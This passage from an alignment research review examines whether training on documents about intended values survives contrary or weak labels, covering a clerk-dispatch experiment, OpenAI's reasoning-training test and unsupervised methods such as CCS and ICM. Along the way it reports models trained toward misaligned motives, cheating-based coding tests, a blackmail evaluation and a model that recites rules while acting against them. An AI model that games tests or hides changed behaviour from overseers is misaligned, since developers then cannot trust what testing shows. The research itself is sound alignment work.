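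Utama and colleagues also varied the number of passes through the data and got consistent results. They attribute the shortcut's return more to the number of labelled examples than to the number of training steps. If that holds for weak labels, developers who want to protect a concept may have to use fewer labels, and stopping early on a large set might not be enough.

### The ship-dispatch experiment

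Baines and colleagues tested documents against contrary examples in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can be motivated either to maximise profit, by choosing the crew with the lowest total price, or to obey a charter that never mentions price. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, any speciality the voyage requires, and fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties.

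They used two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion. Training had three stages:

- Midtraining on documents about clerks who follow the charter, or about clerks who maximise profit, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. A control model read only ordinary text.
- Fine-tuning on about 100 million tokens of general instruction data.
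- Fine-tuning on 8,192 demonstrations of the dispatch task, each with a short answer naming the chosen crew.

In the ambiguous version of the last stage, following the charter and following the profit motive always led to the same choice of crew. In the contrary version, the clerk followed the motive that the documents had *not* described in 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%). The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two motives led to different choices.

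After ambiguous demonstrations, GLM followed the charter in 90% of choices if it had read the charter documents, and chose the most profitable crew in 92% if it had read the profit documents. When 2% of the demonstrations were contrary, these figures fell to 13% and 46%.

The table gives the percentage of choices that followed the motive in the documents, with the control model's percentage for the same motive in brackets. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma was trained on 50 million tokens of documents, counting repeats, and the other models on 190 million.

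| Model | Motive in the documents | Ambiguous demonstrations | 2% contrary demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | Charter | 65 (22) | 9 (8) |
| Gemma 27B | Charter | 75 (43) | 5 (10) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 90 (37) | 13 (5) |
| Gemma 12B | Profit | 81 (69) | 26 (28) |
| Gemma 27B | Profit | 84 (47) | 17 (11) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Profit | 92 (55) | 46 (9) |

In five of the six rows, the contrary demonstrations removed most or all of the documents' advantage over the control. In the last row, GLM's advantage was 37 points with and without contrary demonstrations, although it chose the most profitable crew much less often than before. Baines and colleagues write that this model then followed the charter, but in their full results it still chose profit more often than the charter, by 46% to 38%.

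Each figure comes from one training run, so the exception may be chance. The exception may also depend on the number of documents, since a GLM model trained on only 20 million tokens about profit showed almost no advantage after contrary demonstrations. The researchers did not test larger amounts of profit documents. More charter documents hardly helped. After training on a billion tokens of them and then on contrary demonstrations, GLM followed the charter 17% of the time.

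Contrary demonstrations changed GLM's choices, but it could still answer questions about the charter's rules, recite them when asked how it would pick a crew, and say that it preferred following rules to making money, all at about the same rates as before. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have missed the change.

The model also became more sensitive to price. After ambiguous demonstrations, it kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the charter, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose. The charter apparently still had some influence when following it cost little.

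In another test, 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. Although the unambiguous demonstrations were evenly split, they removed most of the documents' effect. Similarly, in the two-feature example, if the labels match each feature equally often when the two differ, the features end training with equal weights, whatever their initial salience.

#### Why 164 examples have such a large effect

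The number of examples is a safer figure than the number of tokens, though the result sounds most striking in tokens. Baines and colleagues compare 190 million tokens of documents with a much smaller set of contrary demonstrations. They give the size of that set as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix, without explaining the difference. The 164 demonstrations ranged from 300 to 1,200 tokens each, so they could total anywhere from about 49,000 to 197,000 tokens.

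Token counts are also a poor measure of evidence. The model trained only on the assistant's answers, which made up about 2% of each demonstration, so the contrary answers came to a few thousand tokens at most in each pass through the data. But only the contrary demonstrations showed what to do when the motives disagreed, because the other 8,028 were consistent with both motives.

The control models show how informative the 164 examples were. GLM had never read about the charter, yet replacing 2% of its ambiguous demonstrations with ones that favoured the charter raised its charter-following from 37% to 77%. So a model can learn either motive from very few examples if those examples consistently distinguish it from the other. Lovering and colleagues found the same for simple features, where it was sometimes enough for counterexamples to make up 0.1% of the training data.

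### Losing the effect without contrary labels

A concept might fade even when the training labels never contradict it. Baines and colleagues tested this by demonstrating only five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. Every demonstration followed the charter, and the other two rules never affected the answer. In tests where one of those two rules decided the choice, reading the charter documents raised GLM's success rate from 19% to 53% and the larger Gemma's from 26% to 37%. The models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly whether or not they had read the documents.

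Some of this benefit came from worked examples in the documents. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two undemonstrated rules with an equal amount of description, the benefit shrank for both models. They report reductions "by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but these figures could be either the share of the benefit that was lost or the share that remained.

In a separate test on the smaller Gemma, the control followed the charter 22% of the time after ambiguous demonstrations. Ordinary charter documents raised this to 65%, but documents without worked examples raised it only to 37%, so about two-thirds of the benefit depended on the examples. This is a serious limitation for weak-to-strong training, because a supervisor who can't check answers can't reliably write worked examples either, and correct examples would be a form of leakage.

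The researchers then replaced the ambiguous demonstrations with reinforcement learning on equally ambiguous tasks. They transferred the effect of midtraining to a public Gemma 4 chat model by adding the weight changes to it. Without written reasoning, the charter documents gave an advantage of only 8 percentage points after reinforcement learning, compared with 34 after supervised fine-tuning. (The full results table gives 20 points for what appears to be the same supervised comparison.) When the model reasoned first, the advantage started out moderate and shrank slightly during training. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew.

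No reward favoured profit over the charter in these tasks. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the motive that was easier for the model to apply, or the one it already tended to follow.

In a further experiment, models read documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language. The researchers then fine-tuned them on solutions that used four of its unusual rules and never needed another four. This fine-tuning made the models less likely to use the other four rules in tests designed for them. GLM used them in 74.6% of these tests before fine-tuning and 49.6% after 1,024 examples. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, the rate fell from 47.7% to 9.2%.

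Unrelated training can have a similar effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction data. But Tice and colleagues still found a large effect after general instruction and preference training. The documents, models and tests differ too much to say which result is typical.

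### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI tried the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One version was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs chose aligned actions, another on the same number in which AIs chose misaligned ones, and a third on neither set. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

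The effect of the documents faded as the tests became less like them:

- On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on aligned documents scored highest and the one trained on misaligned documents lowest. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on questions drawn from a textbook.
- In chat tests, the aligned and misaligned documents had similar effects on all but two measures. On those two, each set of documents did better once.
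- In tests where the model carried out tasks, such as coding problems that it could solve only by cheating, the three models had similar average scores.

Further reinforcement learning affected the chat and task scores more than the choice of documents did. It also improved alignment on every chat test except one about blackmail, even though it rewarded success at reasoning rather than good conduct. The experiment therefore measures whether the documents' effect outlasts a long period of other training, but doesn't test whether it survives labels that directly contradict it.

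On every chat test, both models trained on documents scored at least as well as the model trained without them. The OpenAI researchers suggest that both sets of documents made the *topic* of AI alignment more salient, regardless of how the AIs in them acted.

This would have both benefits and drawbacks when training on weak labels. The labels would determine whether the model prefers the truth or the supervisor's opinion, and whenever the two differ, the label matches the opinion.

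The salience explanation needs another control, though, because the third model was trained on no extra documents. More training on text of any kind might account for part of the difference. Training a model on documents about an unrelated subject would test this.

### How far the negative results reach

Baines and colleagues also added contrary examples to the email-agent experiment, which used the model spec midtraining of Li and colleagues. They replaced some of the good demonstrations with responses that Claude wrote to violate the specification. When 2% of the demonstrations were contrary, the Qwen2.5 model's share of harmful runs rose from 6% to 31% if it had first trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it had not.

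The model behaved much worse, but the advantage from training on the documents fell only from 38 points to 34. Models trained on the documents did better at every share of contrary examples tested. Even so, at 20% contrary examples, the Qwen2.5 model was as harmful as it had been before either stage of training. The Qwen3 model didn't become that harmful until the share reached 80%.

This differs sharply from the charter results. One reason may be that the charter was new to the models, so the documents had to teach the concept as well as make it prominent. Models already learn a lot about harm and honesty in pretraining, and documents about those subjects can draw on that knowledge. Truth and answer quality are more like harm than like an invented shipping charter, so the email result is a better guide to them. But the email agent's test was also unlike its training conversations, so the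 contrary examples had further to generalise.

Baines and colleagues based their methods on published work and expect leading developers to have more effective ones. They used about a tenth of the instruction data in a full public training process and did no training on human preferences afterwards. Results from the public Gemma 4 chat model, which had received its developer's full training, give some reason to think that fuller training matters. After training with 2% contrary demonstrations, its charter-following fell only from 40% to 29%, while the control stayed at 20%. But in the opposite test, a version trained on profit documents fell from 81% to 53%, just three points above its control.

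The type of document could also matter. OpenAI tested only fictional accounts of AI behaviour but lists several alternatives, including documents about a model's specification and demonstrations of reasoning about it. In the dispatch experiment, the charter documents described the charter but were not designed to reject profit as a motive or to warn the clerk that some past assignments had wrongly gone to the cheapest crew. Such a warning might help a model treat contrary demonstrations as mistakes, but Baines and colleagues cite evidence that models learn poorly from documents containing negations.

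These replies weaken the case against documents but don't show that documents work. Baines and colleagues also cite Cho and colleagues, who found weaker effects when models had to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues tested generative fine-tuning with a real weak supervisor. Its benefit lasted through a full pass over erroneous labels, although leakage or familiarity with the format might explain the benefit. No one has run the corresponding test for documents.

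### Deliberate contradictions and a supervisor's mistakes

The contrary demonstrations in the dispatch task all followed one clear alternative. A weak supervisor's mistakes may be less consistent, but there will usually be far more of them. The two-feature example shows how these two differences have opposite effects on whether the raised concept survives.

In that example, *u* and *v* are the final weights on the intended feature *z* and the competing feature *e*, and *y* is the label. Subtracting one of the two equations for the final weights from the other gives

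u − v = (average of yz − average of ye) / (1 − average of ze).

By the end of training, the model therefore follows whichever feature agrees with the labels more often. In the dispatch task with contrary demonstrations, profit agreed with every label and the charter agreed with 98% of them. This simple model would end up following profit, no matter how salient the documents had made the charter.

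With a weak supervisor, the result depends on how well the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the student ends up following the truth unless it can find another feature that agrees with more than 80% of the labels. If the mistakes look random to the student, it may have no such feature. Weak labels would then disrupt the raised concept less than the dispatch data, even with ten times as many contradictions.

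But a higher error rate also means that a competing feature can match fewer of the labels and still fit them better than the truth does. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the feature has to match more than 98% of them, but if 20% are wrong, 81% is enough, which even a rough approximation of the supervisor can reach.

The table shows this applied to four cases. As before, the intended feature starts at twice the scale of the competing feature, and training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, with very small steps.

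| Labels that contradict the intended feature | Labels that match the competing feature | When the competing feature takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 90% | 1.19 |
| 20% | 70% | Never |

The third row is the original example, and the last row assumes that the two features make their mistakes independently. When the competing feature fits perfectly, it takes over about 11 times sooner if the share of contradictions rises from 2% to 20%. A head start for the intended concept would then help only in very short training.

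The large students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues were probably closer to the last row, and students with human supervisors may be closer to the second. Mistakes that follow a simple pattern, such as approving any confident answer, would be about as consistent as the dispatch demonstrations and much more common.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could compare a supervisor's mistakes directly with the deliberate kind. They would need a task with known answers, such as judging arithmetic solutions, and a small model that labels 20% of the examples wrongly. From these labels they could make three training sets with the same number of errors:

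- the supervisor's own mistakes
- mistakes on randomly chosen examples
- mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as approving long but incorrect solutions

Before training on each set, one copy of the student would read documents explaining that the labels are attempts to identify correct solutions, and another would read an equal amount of unrelated text. The researchers would track both copies' accuracy throughout training, especially on the questions with wrong labels, and repeat each run several times.

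The documents' advantage should last longest with random mistakes and disappear soonest with the simple rule. If the supervisor's own mistakes gave a result like that for random mistakes, the dispatch experiment would be too pessimistic a guide to weak-to-strong training. If the result were closer to that for the simple rule, documents could help only with very little training or some way to identify the wrong labels. Repeating the experiment with error rates from 2% to 40% would show the rate at which the advantage ends. The same experiment could test generative fine-tuning on other copies of the student.

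Developers could first try an easier check, which is to measure how often the student agrees with the supervisor on new questions. If the supervisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a student that always answers correctly will agree with it 80% of the time. A student that agrees 88% of the time must repeat at least eight of the supervisor's 20 mistakes in every hundred questions. Developers don't need the correct answers for this check if they have a good estimate of the supervisor's accuracy.

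## Must the intended concept be known in advance?

Developers can make a concept more prominent only if something in their procedure points to it, such as a name, a collection of task text, or a few imperfect labels. Each of these requires a different kind of knowledge. The table lists what developers need for each method, besides the weak labels they will train on afterwards. In the table, "roughly" means as well as a weak supervisor can.

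| Method | What developers supply | Must they name the intended concept? | Must they judge examples of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative fine-tuning | A body of task text in which the concept varies | No | No |
| A round of weak labels, then a probe | Weak labels and some reliable ones | No | Yes, for a small sample |
| In-context examples | A few weak examples | No | Roughly |
| Infer-and-respond | Weak answers that show the concept | No | Roughly |
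| Instruction in a prompt | A name or short description | Yes | No |
| Documents | A written account with reasons | Yes | Only to write worked examples |
| Steering with the intended concept | Contrasting examples, with and without the concept | Usually | Yes, or have a model do it |
| Concept ablation | A judgement of which learned directions are unwanted | No | No |
| Inoculation and preventative steering | A name or examples for the unwanted concept | No | No |
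| Internal coherence maximization | Unlabelled examples, a task description and a consistency rule | Yes | No |

Generative fine-tuning requires the least advance knowledge, but developers cannot control which concept it strengthens. For concept ablation and inoculation, developers need to know a competing concept instead of the intended one. This may be easier because the main competing concept is what the supervisor would say, which developers can name before they begin.

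### Naming a concept and judging examples of it

People can often name a concept without being able to judge examples of it. A manager with no training in chemistry can ask for true answers about chemistry but can't tell which answers are true. Other people have the opposite problem, like an editor who reliably picks the better of two paragraphs but can't explain the choice. Weak-to-strong research is mostly about people like the manager, so it matters whether naming a concept is enough to raise its salience.

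The cheese experiment suggests that a stated value can sometimes determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but the same word may not work equally well for every model. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how well one language model can pass a concept to another. The sender labels texts according to a written message, such as a definition of a surprising joke ending. The receiver sees only the labelled texts and writes a description of the rule. The sender then labels new texts using that description, and the score measures how closely these labels match those based on the original message.

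Spangher and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,270 criteria for judging jokes, stories, code and other work. On 321 criteria, the models already did about as well as they did on simple rules that a computer can check. On another 884, scores were still rising with model capability. On the remaining 65, scores levelled off below that standard, and many of these criteria depended on identity or social groups, such as a comedian's voice. GPT-5.6, a far more capable model than the 14, did not reach the standard on any of the 65. People do better on many of these criteria. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and agreement was moderate to high on 76% of those.

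The best form of message depended on the model receiving it. No form worked for models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. At 7 billion, an explanation of how the concept works was best for 47% of criteria. At 70 billion, a combination of name, definition, explanation and examples was best for 66%. A name that was enough for one model family needed a definition for another. Adding four labelled examples to a definition barely improved the average score, so examples did not reliably supply what the definition had left out.

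These experiments used prompts and involved no training on weak labels, but they still give developers a reason to test how a particular student interprets a word before relying on it.

### When a more prominent feature competes with the name

Unsupervised methods that look for truth inside a model provided an early warning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a linear probe without labels. Developers write each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and record the model's activations for both versions. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the two versions are true, the loss for each question is

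loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second term is zero when either probability is zero, so it rewards confidence.

A perfect truth probe has a loss of zero, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe for *any* yes-or-no property of the questions can too. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana". A probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for those questions, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the loss would be zero for every question, although the probe would have nothing to do with truth. Developers can't tell from the loss which property the probe has found, and the outcome depends on which one is easiest to find.

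They then tested this in practice on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Their prompt asked explicitly about each review's sentiment. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance for every unsupervised method they tested. The methods often sorted the reviews by the added word instead. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations did contain information about sentiment.

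A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. Her opinions were random, but the unsupervised methods predicted them instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, without representing anyone's opinion.

That explanation does not apply to another experiment, in which the task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except about companies, where she always gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not state her answer to the final question. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the answer she would have given about companies, but remained accurate on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods were mostly unaffected. This resembles the problem with weak labels,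 where a student may learn to predict a supervisor who is reliable on most subjects and consistently wrong on one.

Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to prompting and to probes trained on easier questions. For the tests with distracting features, they used Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model without chat training, and had it answer without written reasoning. In their arithmetic task, they asked the model which solution was more correct, but most methods still lost over 10 percentage points when the prompt also included a professor's answer.

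That drop is partly understandable. Professors are usually right about school arithmetic, so in ordinary text their opinions are good evidence about the answer. Nothing available to the model indicated that this professor's answers were random.

Two other datasets give more direct evidence about the effect of naming a concept in the prompt. LIAR contains political statements, each with one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's labels still matched political leaning better. The only exceptions were ensembles, which combine many probes.

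In Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. With one exception, the methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

Missing knowledge may explain part of the LIAR result. An 8-billion-parameter model won't contain the facts needed to check many political claims, but it can often predict a speaker's politics from the wording. This explanation is less plausible for Civil Comments, because sexually explicit language is easy to recognise.

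A name alone was therefore often not enough to select the intended concept in this pretrained model. Names may work better for models with chat training, since Si and colleagues found that instructions changed an instruction-tuned model's choice of feature far more than a pretrained model's. But students in weak-to-strong experiments are usually pretrained models.

Canavan and colleagues also did no fine-tuning in their tests, and weak labels might supply the information that the name did not. Suppose a supervisor judges 70% of the LIAR statements correctly and makes mistakes equally often about both parties. Correctness then matches 70% of the labels and political leaning only 50%, so even these poor labels favour the intended concept. A supervisor who tends to believe one party would remove much of that advantage.

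### Letting the model label its own examples

If names and human labels are both unreliable, developers could have the model work out the concept for itself. *Internal coherence maximization* (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It gives every possible set a score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

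The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which should happen when all the labels follow one concept that the model understands. The number α, initially 50, weights this sum. Counting contradictions helps exclude trivial solutions, such as labelling everything true.

The search has five steps:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the existing labels.
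3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a number that falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, revisiting old labels as well as adding new ones, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

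With the published settings, the search has an 82% chance at the first step of keeping a change that lowers the score by 2, and about a 21% chance at the thousandth. Keeping such changes early on helps the search escape bad starting labels.

An example from Wen and colleagues shows why ICM still needs the intended concept to be named. One pair of statements says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. Another pair makes the same comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Consistency allows only one true statement in each pair. Labels that favour honesty and correct code fit together well, but so do labels that favour lying and cheating. The word "harmless" makes the model prefer the labels that favour honesty, and without it the reversed labels could be just as coherent.

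The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models fine-tuned on ICM's labels, models fine-tuned on external labels, and CCS probes. The external labels are correct, except for Alpaca, where each comes from a single human annotator.

| Task | ICM labels | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
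| Helpful and harmless replies (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Which blogger is a man | 79.7 | 80.5 | Not reported |

People can sometimes name a concept without being able to judge examples of it reliably, as in the blog task. Wen and colleagues showed five people pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The annotators understood the question but were right only 60% of the time. ICM did about as well as training on correct labels, so naming the concept was enough here.

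In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, then used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

#### How much the search contributes

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested simpler methods in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. One filled the prompt with randomly labelled examples. On the three main tasks, this recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and a long prompt of correctly labelled ones. A better method used the model's answers from one round as examples in the next, while enforcing consistency, and recovered 83% to 100% of the gap without ICM's search.

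Examples with random labels could help only by making the task clearer, as in the experiment by Min and colleagues. This makes ICM's results less remarkable as a discovery of hidden concepts.

Label leakage may also have inflated ICM's original accuracy on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for this task as forbidding two different answers from both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule used in the experiment relied on the correct labels, because it forced all the wrong answers to a question to share one label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Saint Petersburg. If the model labels London as wrong, the rule also marks Saint Petersburg as wrong.

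Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Developers without correct labels to measure accuracy against wouldn't know when to stop the search.

Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved the accuracy of fine-tuning on correct labels by about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and some collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which no method for drawing out existing knowledge can do. They did not test ICM with the larger training set.

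#### Poems about the sun

ICM scored at chance on the poems about the sun, a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. In each pair, only one poem mentioned the sun. Suppose two developers have the same pairs and the same task description, but one prefers the poem that mentions the sun and the other prefers the poem that doesn't. ICM receives identical inputs from both, so it produces the same labels for both, apart from random variation in the search. If those labels are 70% accurate for one developer, they are 30% accurate for the other, and the average is always 50%. No such method can do better on average, even with a better search, because the inputs contain nothing about the developer's preference.

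When ICM succeeds, the model's existing idea of the task must already be close to the developers'. Similarly, the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that methods like ICM succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the data. Wen and colleagues write that ICM still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution.

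### Finding several concepts and choosing one

Developers could use unlabelled examples to find several concepts that are prominent in the model, and then use a small amount of outside information to choose among them, which takes much less information than teaching the model a concept. In the poem task, suppose the candidates are "mentions the sun" and "doesn't mention the sun", and a supervisor who likes the sun labels 70% of pairs correctly. The majority of 21 labels would point to the right candidate about 97% of the time.

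Weak labels can't distinguish truth from the supervisor's opinion, though, because the opinion matches every label. Distinguishing them requires better information, and there are three proposals for where to get it.

#### Easy cases

Canavan and colleagues used easy questions with reliable labels, such as whether one number is larger than another. In one method, they trained a single probe jointly on these labels and on the CCS loss for the unlabelled hard questions. In another, they collected up to 256 probes and gave more weight to those that were more likely, on the easy questions, to score a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A probe that had a 0.9 probability of doing so received about 20 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.6.

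These methods sometimes resisted the distracting features better than existing ones, but not reliably. On LIAR, only the weighted ensembles built from principal components followed factual correctness. They failed on Civil Comments, where only prompting with the model's own earlier answers succeeded, and that method had failed on LIAR.

Even these results are slightly inflated, because training a probe without labels doesn't determine which of its two ends means "true", and Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to decide.

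Easy cases were more useful for detecting malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, the methods that relied on those examples did poorly because the concept hardly varied in the data. Their chance of scoring a malicious sequence above a safe one never exceeded 0.75. A probe trained only on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, so the transfer from easy questions depended on the student model.

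Easy cases also have a weakness that none of these tests measured. Their labels can rule out concepts like political leaning or punctuation, but they can't rule out the supervisor's opinion, because it matches the truth on easy questions.

#### Agreement among probes

An ensemble can also work without easy labels. Canavan and colleagues added probes one at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This combines many weak signals into a stronger one, but the procedure does not favour truth over another feature that many probes detect. For example, if most of the probes respond to political leaning, the ensemble will too.

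#### Human inspection

Developers could instead list the candidates and have people identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. They argue that representing the beliefs of political groups, famous people and followers of various superstitions helps a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They have no experimental result to support this, and there seems to be no published test in which people choose from such a list.

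A long list of candidates may be manageable if people can check a few answers reliably. When each checked answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten answers are enough to choose among 1,000. Developers could learn more from each check by picking questions on which the leading candidates disagree. If truth and the supervisor's opinion differ on 20% of questions, only about two of ten random checks would distinguish them, while all ten targeted checks would. Real probes make mistakes, so developers would need more checks and could not reject a candidate for a single error.

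The last remaining candidates would be the hardest to separate. One might be the truth and another might be what the human checkers believe. These two agree on every question the checkers answer correctly, and when the checkers are wrong, their answers count as evidence for the second.
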